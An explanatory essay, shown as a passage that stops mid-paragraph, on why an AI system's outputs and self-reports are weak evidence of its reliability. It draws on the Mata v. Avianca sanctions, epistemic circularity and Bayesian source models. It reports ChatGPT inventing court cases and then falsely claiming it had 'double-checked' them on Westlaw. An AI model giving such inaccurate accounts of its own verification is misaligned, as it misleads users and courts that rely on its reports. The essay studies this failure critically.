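# When an AI system's output is offered as evidence that the system is reliable

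## How an output can be used to vouch for the system that made it

People base much of their opinion of an AI system on what it produces, such as an answer, a program, a research paper or sometimes a statement about its own accuracy. Often someone also offers the output as evidence that the system deserves trust. The strength of this evidence depends on how the output was produced and what people want to conclude from it. The output may come from a model alone, a model with a search engine and other tools, or a process in which people choose, correct and approve the result. Here, "source" refers to any of these.

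An early and unusually well documented example comes from a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed decisions supporting the opposite view. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of search engine. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on such claims, then asked for supporting case law, then for more cases. Several of the cases ChatGPT supplied did not exist, including *Varghese v.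 China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling by a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the decisions it cited, and filed it on March 1.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. The judge searched and could not find them either, and in April he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts, which had also come from ChatGPT.

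Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, transcribed screenshots of Schwartz asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real. He asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and the answer was yes. He asked for the source, and the reply contained an apology for earlier confusion and a claim that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. He asked whether the other cases were fake, and the answer was that they were real too. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT had no means of double-checking anything.

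Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when and why he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, so neither the timing nor his reason is certain. In May he said ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was invented, and that the "yes" had confirmed his suspicion of ChatGPT. Castel held the change of story against him and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

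The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit had meanwhile confirmed that the *Varghese* decision was not authentic. Its docket number belonged to a different case, and its citation in the law reports belonged to yet another. A second invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

### Four uses of output as evidence

ChatGPT gave Schwartz a self-report, which is a system's statement about its own accuracy, confidence, values or conduct. Other examples are "I am sure" and "95% confident" displayed next to a chatbot's answer. An outsider can examine only the statement itself. Anyone who accepts it because the system is usually right already assumes the reliability that the statement was supposed to support, a fault that philosophers call epistemic circularity.

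A displayed artifact is different because people can examine the finished product. Suppose a developer posts a small browser game with a note that its model wrote all of it from one sentence. Anyone can play the game and find out whether it works, but players cannot see how many failed games the developer threw away first or how many bugs a person fixed by hand.

Self-grading is the use of a system, or a close relative of it, to judge its own output, as when a laboratory has a model score its own test answers. A Louisiana lawyer did something close to this in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces the ruling. The lawyer had Claude, Anthropic's model, draft a brief, and a human law clerk found invented quotations in it. He then told Claude about the errors, trusted it to correct them, and filed the second version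 without review. That version contained new inventions, and the judge sanctioned him $1,000. Claude gave no formal grade, but because nobody read the second version, the lawyer in effect relied on Claude to judge whether the quotations were now right.

Finally, a company that sells a coding assistant may announce that the assistant wrote most of its own latest version. Customers can judge for themselves whether the new version works, but usually only the company knows who did what in making it. Its engineers will have picked the tasks, read the code and rejected some of it. A good product is therefore evidence about the assistant and the engineers together, and using it does not show how much of the credit belongs to the assistant alone.

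### Existence claims and reliability claims

Reliability is how often a source gets things right over a stated range of tasks and conditions. A figure such as "90% reliable" means little without that range. Schwartz asked for decisions on an unusual point where aviation law meets bankruptcy law, and a request for famous Supreme Court cases would have been a different task, probably with a different success rate. Conditions matter too. The non-profit Free Law Project now provides a connector that lets an AI assistant search real court records, and an assistant with that connector is a different source from the same assistant without it.

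"Right" also needs a definition. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) separates several ways a legal citation can go wrong: the case may not exist, it may exist but not support the point, or another court may have overturned it. Free Law Project's lookup tool tests only whether the case exists. A chatbot could score very well on that test while often citing cases that don't support its argument. In *Mata*, most of the real authorities in the brief also failed to support the points the lawyers cited them for.

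Much confusion about AI output comes from mixing up two kinds of claim. An existence claim is that a source can produce a certain result at least once, and a reliability claim is that it produces correct results at a stated rate. One working program proves the existence claim, however many failures follow, but is little evidence of the rate. Schwartz had verified two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's research service, which established that ChatGPT could supply a real citation. But the lawyers eventually conceded that ChatGPT had invented six of the nine decisions the judge ordered them to produce, and a seventh did not exist as cited.

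Over repeated tries, a system can be very likely to succeed at least once and very unlikely to succeed every time. A source that succeeds on one in five independent tries has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding all ten times. Real systems do not follow this simple model, since some tasks are easy for them and others hopeless, but the two measures still differ widely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports ten runs per task for a computer-operating agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and on all ten runs for only about 36%. On roughly 42% of the tasks, then, it both succeeded and failed, so a person who saw a single run could have concluded either that it could do the task or that it couldn't. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer agents may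 well do better on both measures.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more narrowly. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, it divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all measured separately from average accuracy. Its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. This is sensible for someone who must plan around a system, because predictable failures are easier to handle than erratic ones. By this definition, a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. But people who offer an output as a reason to trust its source normally want to know how often the source is right, which the consistency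 score doesn't measure. Average accuracy, in turn, doesn't show whether a system that averages 50% fails the same half of its tasks every time or fails at random, which is one more reason to state the range of tasks precisely.

Failures reported without the total number of attempts are as hard to interpret as successes reported that way. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, profiled him in November 2026. Hicks notes that more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers and that most of the others involve people representing themselves. Nobody has counted how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI in the same period, so these numbers can't show how often such filings contain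 invented material. Charlotin thinks the cases are few, all things considered.

The trend in cases is easier to interpret than the total. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Meanwhile, use of AI in law firms seems to have grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer bad filings from more users suggests a falling error rate, which Charlotin mostly credits to better models and tools. Some of the fall could also come from lawyers who now check citations before they file. In that case, models and lawyers together have become more reliable, but we can't tell from the count how much of the gain comes from the models.

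### Evidence that would have appeared either way

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the claim's odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

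Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a lawyer 100 citations, of which 80 are real and 20 are invented. He picks one at random, so the odds that it is real are 4 to 1. He then looks it up in a database that lacks one in ten of the real cases and contains none of the invented ones, and the search finds nothing. That result has a probability of 0.1 if the case is real and 1 if it is invented, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 29%. Counting the cases gives the same result, because the database lacks 8 real cases and all 20 invented ones, and 8 out of 28 is about 29%.

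Now he asks the chatbot whether the case is real. Suppose it says yes whether or not the case exists. The probability of a yes is then 1 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In the head count, all 28 missing citations get a yes, so the answer doesn't help him tell the 8 from the 20. A more emphatic yes wouldn't help either, if the chatbot is equally emphatic about real and nonexistent cases.

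Schwartz drew a different conclusion from his own failed search for *Varghese*. He told the court that he had not found the decision and supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get. This is in principle a fair argument about the likelihood ratio. If the database lacked half of all real cases, a failed search would have a ratio of 0.5, and the odds that the case was real would fall only to 2 to 1. The argument became much harder to sustain once Avianca's lawyers and then the judge also failed to find the case. Each further failure lowers the odds again, though by less if all the databases lack the same obscure cases.

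The same test applies to how a document looks. Schwartz also said that the invented cases had captions, judges' names and detailed facts that sounded authentic. Real opinions have all of these too, so they did little to help a reader tell real cases from fake ones. But Castel found that the legal analysis in *Varghese* was gibberish, that the plaintiff's first name changed partway through, and that the text stopped without a conclusion. Such flaws are rare in real appeals court opinions, so a careful reader who saw them would have thought the case much less likely to be real.

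ChatGPT's assurance plausibly had a ratio near 1. By Willison's explanation, a chatbot of that kind continues a conversation in a likely way, and a common reply to "are you sure?" is "yes, I double-checked". But when he asked ChatGPT that May for a summary of *Varghese*, it sometimes invented one and sometimes replied that it could find no information about the case, so its output may have depended a little on whether a case was real. If it confirmed every real case and nine in ten invented ones, a yes would have a ratio of about 1.1 and would raise the lawyer's 29% to 31%. To find the true ratio, someone would have to ask it about many real and many invented cases, knowing from another source which were which.

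How strongly an output supports a claim about the system that made it depends on the claim. Suppose a developer posts a working browser game written by a model. Barring fraud or human help, the game proves that a model can write one, but it may not show how reliably the model does so. If the developer made fifty attempts and posted the best, they would almost certainly have a good game to post whether the model succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten. The likelihood ratio between those two claims is therefore close to 1, so the game is almost no evidence for the higher success rate, even though it works perfectly.

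Schwartz's second account of his exchange with ChatGPT, whether or not it was true, contains a sound inference. By then the judge and Avianca's lawyers had given him good reason to think that *Varghese* did not exist. A chatbot whose assurances were reliable would probably have told him the case was not real. ChatGPT told him it was, which was evidence against relying on its assurances about the other cases.

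## Why a source cannot simply certify itself

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say he was honest whether or not he was. Reid was criticising René Descartes, who had used reasoning to argue that human reason is trustworthy. Reid argued that if we don't know whether reasoning is trustworthy, we can't find out by reasoning more.

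The same fault is easy to see in Schwartz's question to ChatGPT but harder to see in an argument from a track record, which is a list of past successes and failures. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considers how someone might use a track record to show that sense perception is reliable. You collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed through their senses and find out how many were true. For example, a friend believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You look, see a goldfinch and record a success. If 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true, you conclude that perception is reliable.

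But you used perception to check the beliefs. A camera outside the window wouldn't avoid this, because someone has to look at the photographs, and if a machine reads the photographs, someone has to read its display. Successful predictions can't independently show that perception is reliable either, because we find out whether a prediction succeeded by looking.

Alston distinguishes this from the crude circularity of "it is true, therefore it is true". Your premises are about goldfinches and the like, not the reliability of perception. But you accepted them by trusting your eyes. If someone kept asking why you believed there was a goldfinch, you would eventually have to answer that your eyes are reliable, which is what you set out to show.

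A crystal ball could pass the same test. In a later book, which the Encyclopedia quotes, Alston grants that if crystal balls are reliable, a fortune teller can use a track record to show that they are. She looks into the ball to learn what will happen, then looks again to learn whether it did. But the owner of a useless ball could do the same and get an equally good record. We test sources to find out which ones to trust, and this test doesn't separate good sources from bad ones.

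### Roxanne and Raymond

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) retells a smaller case that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel made up in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, notices that the reading matches the tank, and counts one correct reading. On the second day the gauge reads a quarter, and she counts another. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

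Her conclusion happens to be true, but her ten days of work gave her no reason to believe it, because she would have counted ten correct readings even if the gauge were broken. She built a track record for the gauge by checking its readings only against themselves, a procedure philosophers call bootstrapping.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot two hundred questions over a year about daily life in medieval Georgia, believes every answer and looks nothing up. He can't remember a single wrong answer, so he tells a friend that the chatbot is excellent on medieval history. But he never did anything that could have shown him a mistake. A developer would make the same error by marking a model's test answers against a key that the model had written. If the model gives the same answers both times, it will score 100% whatever its accuracy.

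Barnett contrasts Roxanne with Raymond, who is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets a stranger, not knowing which kind he is, and asks "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification, because Raymond accepts the stranger's direct claim to be reliable. A person does the same thing when they ask a chatbot whether its legal answers are accurate and believe it when it says yes.

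Both procedures are circular, but only Roxanne's was certain to favor the source. Raymond's question could have exposed the stranger as a fool. Knights and knaves both answer yes to it, while a fool says no half the time, so a no would have proved that the stranger was a fool. In 1992 the philosopher Keith DeRose defended Descartes similarly. He pointed out that a faculty could turn out to undermine itself when we use it to examine itself, so it is of some significance if it doesn't.

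Barnett accepts that self-verification, unlike bootstrapping, can supply some evidence. On an island with only knights and fools, Raymond would have some reason to raise his opinion of a stranger who said yes, though he should give this less weight than the same stranger's word about someone else. But the evidence is often too weak to justify belief, and it doesn't help at all against knaves, because a yes makes "knight" and "knave" more likely to the same degree while making "fool" less likely. Self-verification therefore wouldn't have answered Descartes's worry that a demon had designed his mind to go wrong, since his reason would then have been like a knave.

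A chatbot could be right about most things and still vouch for itself whenever asked, as the man in Reid's example does. It needn't resemble any of the islanders. A knave, for instance, says yes because he gets every question wrong.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Vogel meant Roxanne's case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. By that theory, she seems justified at every step. Her eyes are reliable, so she is justified in believing the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, even though she doesn't know it, so she is justified in believing the tank is full. It follows that the reading matches the tank, and ten matches out of ten look like a good basis for concluding that the gauge is reliable. Most philosophers who have discussed the case think something must be wrong, but they disagree about what.

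Vogel blamed the last step, where Roxanne infers from ten matches that her gauge is reliable. He proposed a rule against using a way of forming beliefs to establish its own reliability. But ten genuine matches would be excellent evidence. If the gauge has five possible readings, as Barnett supposes, a gauge that gave readings at random would be right ten days in a row only about once in ten million tries. If Roxanne had good reason to believe that her gauge had been right ten times, it would be very odd to tell her to keep an open mind about whether it was reliable.

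Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, makes a similar objection using a test of colour vision. Someone holds up coloured cards, and Cohen looks at each one, believes that it has the colour it appears to have, and counts a success. Suppose an oracle has told him that his colour vision is reliable if it is ever right a certain number of times in a row. Once he has counted that many successes, he can deduce that it is reliable. Vogel's rule must then either forbid him to draw an obvious conclusion from things he has good reason to believe, or allow the absurd argument. Cohen also asks why a rule should let him use his colour vision to establish that it has a perfect record but not that it is reliable. He concludes that the reasoning already fails at the first card.

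In 2002 Cohen stated the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Roxanne doesn't know this about her gauge, so under Cohen's principle she can't learn from its reading on the first day that the tank is full. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the principle must be stricter to block her reasoning, because Cohen's wording would let her come to know about the fuel and the gauge's reliability at the same moment, once all her beliefs fitted together. The stricter version would require her to know that the gauge was reliable before she learned anything from it.

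Barnett holds a similar view about justified belief and concludes that there is nothing specially wrong with asking a source about itself. Roxanne and Raymond go wrong because they trust a source they have no reason to trust. This would be a mistake on any subject, for example if Raymond took the stranger's word about the weather.

If Schwartz had too little reason to trust ChatGPT's assurance that its citation in *Mata* was real, he also had too little reason to trust the citation itself. On Barnett's view, trusting the citation was as serious a mistake as trusting the assurance. The novelist's error likewise began with the first answer he believed, a year before he made his recommendation.

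Earlier evidence of reliability reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, argues that people can still bootstrap even if they must know a source is reliable before they learn from it, and compares the error to generalising from a small or biased sample. In a case Barnett adapts from him, Charles knows that his barometer is at least reliable and thinks it equally likely to be perfect or merely reliable. He treats every reading as certain for a hundred days, then counts a hundred correct readings and concludes that the barometer is perfect.

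Suppose, as Barnett does, that a merely reliable barometer is right 95% of the time. Charles can reasonably be confident in each reading, but not certain of it. Such a barometer has about a 0.6% chance of being right a hundred times in a row, so if his isn't perfect, his record almost certainly contains errors that he has counted as successes. He started with even odds that it was perfect, so he should still think there is about an even chance that the record has no errors. People can make the same mistake with a model they know scored 95% on a test. If they believe everything it tells them for a few months and notice no errors, they may decide that it is more than 95% accurate, though they have learned nothing new about its accuracy.

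Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, looks at the design of the test, starting from the old idea that an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't give her justification for the opposite claim, and knows that she will end up justified in believing the claim if it is true. Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few odd cases involving things like memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation. He connects this with Karl Popper's view that we can test a theory only if some result could show it to be false.

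He gives the example of a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to tell the court about his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if the rumour is true and make up convincing ones if it is false. The rumour is true, and so is every story he tells. But the king learns nothing about the rumour from them, because his order ensured that he would hear such stories either way.

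A company would be in the king's position if it instructed its chatbot to tell users that its answers were accurate, then cited those assurances as evidence. Anyone can apply Titelbaum's idea before running a test by asking what result would lower their confidence in the system. If no result would, they don't need to run the test.

Passing this check doesn't make a test good, though. Raymond's question is not a no-lose investigation, because a no would have exposed a foolish stranger, but the yes he got doesn't justify him in trusting the man. Titelbaum allows that bootstrapping may have faults besides the one he describes. Cohen concedes that his card test provides some evidence. If the cards had seemed to change colour while he looked at them, he would have had a reason to doubt his eyes, so he has slight evidence that they are reliable because this didn't happen. But eyes that always saw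 red as green would have passed the same test. Similarly, the novelist would have learned something if the chatbot had contradicted itself about medieval Georgia. Because it never did, he has a little evidence that it is consistent, but it could be consistently repeating the same mistakes.

### The case for some circularity

If we apply these diagnoses to everything, we may end up knowing nothing. Cohen begins his 2010 paper with two principles that both look reasonable. The first is that we can't have justified beliefs from perception until we are justified in believing that perception is reliable. The second is that we can't be justified in believing this until we have some justified beliefs from perception, since we could only find it out by observation. Together they imply that we can never have justified beliefs from perception. Ancient Greek sceptics raised the same problem when they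 argued that we need a reliable method to tell which beliefs are true, and that we need some true beliefs to tell which methods are reliable.

Alston avoids the problem by rejecting the first principle. Suppose that when you seem to see a tree and have no reason for doubt, you are justified in believing that there is a tree, even without a prior view about whether your eyes are reliable. The premises of the track-record argument are then justified, and you can conclude by ordinary induction that perception is reliable. You rely on your eyes throughout, but you don't first have to justify relying on them.

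Alston also argues that asking for more is arbitrary. Suppose seeing a tree is not enough, and you must also be justified in believing that seeing is reliable. By the same reasoning, you would then need a further belief that seeing combined with this belief is reliable, then another about the new combination, and so on. At some point a condition has to be sufficient just by holding, and he asks why seeing the tree shouldn't already be sufficient in this way.

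James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will be open to scepticism. Someone who agrees might accept even Roxanne's reasoning if the alternative is knowing nothing at all. Titelbaum says that he could consider accepting bootstrapping in general on those grounds, but that he objects much more deeply to no-lose investigations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution to the problem.

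A ban on circularity would also rule out much more than defenses of perception. Steup (2013) argues in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory, and that if all epistemic circularity were vicious, nobody could give a good argument that anything is reliable, even a car. You could hardly argue that your car is reliable without remembering how often it has started. Steup instead judges circular arguments case by case. He considers it foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, because crystal balls are plainly unreliable, and dogmatic to call a witness reliable only because the witness says so. But he thinks that when a witness has given a lot of testimony, we can use it critically to judge how reliable the witness is.

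Alston admits that his solution has a limit. Suppose you try to justify your trust in perception, then each premise you used to do so, and so on until no question is left. You will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the crude sense. He writes that we can justify any particular belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also justify everything that supports it.

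### Whether the defence covers an AI system

Alston's defence applies to what he calls basic sources. A source is basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from the source itself. Perception as a whole is plausibly basic, and so are memory and reasoning. If we refused to trust them until we had independent evidence of their reliability, we would have no source left from which to get that evidence.

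A chatbot isn't a basic source. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit could tell whether the *Varghese* decision was authentic without asking ChatGPT. Roxanne's gauge isn't basic either, since she could check the tank with a dipstick. We can withhold trust from an unchecked gauge or chatbot and still know a great deal, including how to check it, so the threat of scepticism gives us no reason to accept its output as evidence of its own reliability. Someone who checks a chatbot does rely on her own eyes and memory, and she can't fully establish their reliability without circular reasoning. But she relied on them before the chatbot existed, and everyone she might want to convince relies on their own eyes and memory too.

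Barnett draws the line in a similar place, for a different reason. He suggests that we may be entitled to use our own faculties without first showing that they are reliable, but not to trust outside sources, such as other people or fuel gauges, without doing so. His view would therefore let us use perception to confirm that perception is reliable, and still reject Roxanne's reasoning. A chatbot is an outside source to its users. Other philosophers hold that we have a default right to assume, without evidence, that perception is reliable. It would be hard to claim such a right for a particular company's model when we know that other models have invented court cases.

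The comparison with perception could become closer in areas where people have no other way to check. If a model gives an answer that no living expert can evaluate, the only evidence about that answer may, for a time, come from the model. This still wouldn't make the model a basic source, because people could test it on similar questions whose answers they know, or wait to see whether its predictions came true. They might learn less this way than they would like, in which case they should trust the answer less. A difficult or slow check doesn't entitle anyone to skip it and believe the answer anyway.

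Checks that only look separate are more dangerous. Alston considers a person who supports one source with a second and the second with the first, which is still circular. The lawyers in *Mata* did something even simpler when they backed up ChatGPT's citations with excerpts from ChatGPT. A less obvious case would be a researcher who has one chatbot check another's citations without knowing that both rely on the same faulty database.

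Steup's account of benign circularity applies better to AI, because chatbots produce a great deal of testimony. A reader can compare a chatbot's answers with each other and with what he already knows. Castel did this when he caught the changing name and the nonsensical analysis in *Varghese*. He used ChatGPT's output as evidence about ChatGPT without having to believe any of it. He also used his own knowledge of how appeals courts write, which ChatGPT had not given him. This kind of reading is better at exposing a bad source than at confirming a good one, because an invented decision with consistent names and competent analysis would also survive it.

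### Convincing someone who doubts the source

Alston thinks that a circular argument can justify a belief, but he agrees that it can't rationally persuade someone who rejects the conclusion. A person who doubted that perception is reliable would also doubt that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and so wouldn't accept the premises. The argument can still help someone who relies on her eyes every day and has begun to wonder whether she has good reasons to. She already accepts the premises in practice, and the argument can bring her to accept the conclusion openly.

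The Encyclopedia distinguishes two senses of "showing" that something is reliable. In the first, you need a good argument from premises that you are justified in believing. In the second, your audience must also accept those premises. Some philosophers think that circular arguments fail only in the second sense. Roxanne's case suggests otherwise, because her reasoning seems worthless even though nobody doubts the gauge and she has nobody to convince. And once a person has serious doubts of her own, she can't show reliability even in the first sense. If she suspects that her colour vision is faulty, she is no longer justified in believing that the cards are the colours they seem to be, so she can't use those beliefs to regain her confidence.

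A developer can have good reason to trust a model when its customers don't. Suppose the developer's engineers have compared thousands of the model's answers with results they already knew, and nearly all were right. They are justified in trusting it on questions of that kind, and their reasoning isn't circular. A customer who hasn't seen the comparison doesn't share their justification. If the developer offers her the model's own statement that it is accurate, she has no more reason to believe that statement than anything else the model tells her. The developer would do better to show her the comparison or let her make her own.

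In *Mata*, the excerpts could persuade only a reader who already trusted ChatGPT, but people could accept the clerk's answer about *Varghese* whatever they thought of chatbots.

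## How much one output should change our estimate of its source

Philosophers who discuss Roxanne's fuel gauge mostly ask whether she is justified in trusting it at all. A user who already trusts a chatbot to some degree has the more practical problem of deciding how much its next answer should raise or lower that trust. If the user can't look the answer up, they can only compare it with what they already think is likely to be true.

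*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and then sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that they do. It seems reasonable for her to think less of the acquaintance's judgement. But if she thought highly of it before, she should also become a little less sure about vaccines. She is uncertain of both opinions and has to revise them together.

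### A source that either knows or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann built a simple model of this problem in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They had in mind scientific instruments, such as a technique for dating archaeological finds, but the model works equally well for a witness or a chatbot. It allows only two kinds of source: reliable ones, which are always right, and unreliable ones, which say "yes" with a fixed probability, *a*, regardless of the truth.

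The user doesn't know which kind she has. Before the source says anything, she gives a probability of r to its being reliable and a probability of P(H) to some claim, H. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the two are independent, so that learning which kind of source she had would not by itself change her opinion of H. If the source then asserts H, her new probability that it is reliable is:

P(H)r / (P(H)r + (1 − r)a)

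The numerator is the probability that the source is reliable and H is true, since a reliable source asserts H only when H is true. The denominator adds to this the probability that the source is unreliable and asserts H.

Suppose r is 0.3 and a is 0.5, so an unreliable source in effect tosses a coin. Out of a thousand chatbots, 300 would then be reliable and 700 would toss coins. If you ask them all about a claim that you consider 90% likely, about 270 of the reliable ones and 350 of the coin-tossers will say yes. The probability that a chatbot that says yes is reliable is therefore 270/620, or about 44%, up from 30%. If you consider the claim only 10% likely, about 30 of the reliable chatbots and 350 of the coin-tossers will say yes, so the probability falls from 30% to about 8%.

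Your confidence in the claim also rises, from 90% to 94% for the likely claim and from 10% to 17% for the unlikely one. As in Anna's case, a surprising assertion makes the claim more believable and the source less so. People seem to reason somewhat like this. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model in an experiment and found that participants at first lowered their opinion of a source that supported an unlikely hypothesis.

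The likelihood ratio for "this source is reliable" is P(H)/a, where P(H) is the probability you gave the claim beforehand and a is the probability that an unreliable source would assert it. Your trust should rise if P(H) is greater than a, so a chatbot can gain trust just by saying plausible things. Suppose you are 30% confident that a chatbot is reliable, and it affirms five unrelated claims, each of which you thought 90% likely. If an unreliable source had a 50% chance of affirming each one, your trust should rise to 89%, even though you have checked none of the claims.

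A surprising result should lower your trust in its source until someone checks it, even if it is true. When the chatbot makes its unlikely claim, you can't tell a discovery from a mistake, so your trust should fall to 8%. If you then check the claim and find that it is true, P(H) becomes 1 and your trust rises to 46%. If it is false, your trust falls to zero, because a reliable source in this model never makes a mistake.

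That last result is too harsh for real sources. In 2011 the philosopher Erik Olsson published a model in which a source can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, and the user assigns probabilities across that range. Suppose she starts with a distribution from Merdes and colleagues' simulations, under which she expects the source to be right two-thirds of the time. By Olsson's formula, a claim she thought 90% likely raises this expectation to 74%, and a claim she thought 10% likely lowers it to 55%. The changes are smaller than in Bovens and Hartmann's model but go in the same direction.

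The choice of *a* matters more. Merdes and colleagues point out that real sources don't usually answer at random, and the coin only stands in for the user's ignorance of how an unreliable source works. We know something about how a chatbot works. Language models learn to produce likely text, so an unreliable one will tend to say plausible things whether or not they are true. If it would affirm a claim nine times out of ten when the claim sounds 90% likely, P(H) and *a* are equal, and hearing the claim shouldn't change your trust in the chatbot. The five plausible claims that raised your trust so much would then have no effect on it.

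The same reasoning limits how much a surprising answer should lower our trust in its source. Suppose a chemist is 30% confident that a chatbot is reliable. She asks it which one of a hundred compounds will work, and has no idea herself. Each compound has a 1% chance of being the right one, so a reliable chatbot had a 1% chance of naming the one it did. An unreliable chatbot that picked at random had the same chance, so her confidence should stay at 30%. If she tests the compound and it works, her confidence should rise to about 98%, because an unreliable chatbot would rarely have guessed correctly.

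### Asking the source about itself

Bovens and Hartmann's formula doesn't apply directly to the question "Are you reliable?" They assume that the truth of the claim is independent of the reliability of the source, and here the two are the same thing. But the model is easy to adapt. A reliable source will truthfully say yes, and an unreliable one will say yes with probability a, so after a yes the probability that the source is reliable is:

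r / (r + (1 − r)a)

If r is 0.3 and a is 0.5, a yes raises trust from 30% to 46%. Raymond is in this position on an island of knights and fools, which confirms that he could learn something from his question. If a is 0.9, a yes raises trust only to 32%. If unreliable sources always call themselves reliable, a is 1 and a yes leaves trust unchanged at r.

When a chatbot vouches for itself, the probability that it is reliable can reach 46%, the same as when you checked its unlikely claim and found it true. The figures match because in both cases a reliable source was certain to say yes and a coin-tosser had an even chance of doing so. But a real chatbot is unlikely to have the same a for both questions. A developer can easily train or instruct it to vouch for itself every time, but can only make it right about unlikely claims every time by making it reliable.

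This agrees with the idea behind Titelbaum's no-lose investigations, because a yes can raise trust only if a no would have lowered it. If a is 0.5, the user should expect a yes 65% of the time, which raises her trust to 46%, and a no 35% of the time, which lowers it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these two levels of trust average to the 30% she started with.

Sources that nearly always say yes cause trouble on other subjects too. Bovens and Hartmann describe a hypothesis with several testable consequences, all checked with one instrument, and find that a second positive result can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable, would usually give positive results if it were, and is checking consequences that are only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose an AI reviewer that you don't much trust is checking whether a program is ready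 to release, and it approves first the menus and then the help pages. Neither approval is strong evidence that the program is ready, but together they suggest that the reviewer approves everything.

### Why agreement is not enough

Many users judge a chatbot partly by whether it gives the same answer each time. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, which treats an unreliable source as answering by coin toss, this consistency is good evidence of reliability. Suppose you have no opinion about a claim and think a source is 30% likely to be reliable. If you ask it about the claim five times and it says yes each time, that probability should rise to 87%, because a coin toss would give five yeses only about 3% of the time. But a chatbot that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, and the model doesn't allow for a source that is consistently wrong. If an unreliable chatbot would repeat its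 first answer, the other four yeses add no evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

Olsson's model allows for sources that are consistently wrong. Merdes and colleagues tested whether this helps by simulating agents that each received ten reports about a single yes-or-no claim. The source's true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. The agents started with no opinion about the claim and expected the source to be right about two-thirds of the time. One group revised its trust in the source after every report using Olsson's formula, a second used a version of Bovens and Hartmann's formula, and a third never revised its trust.

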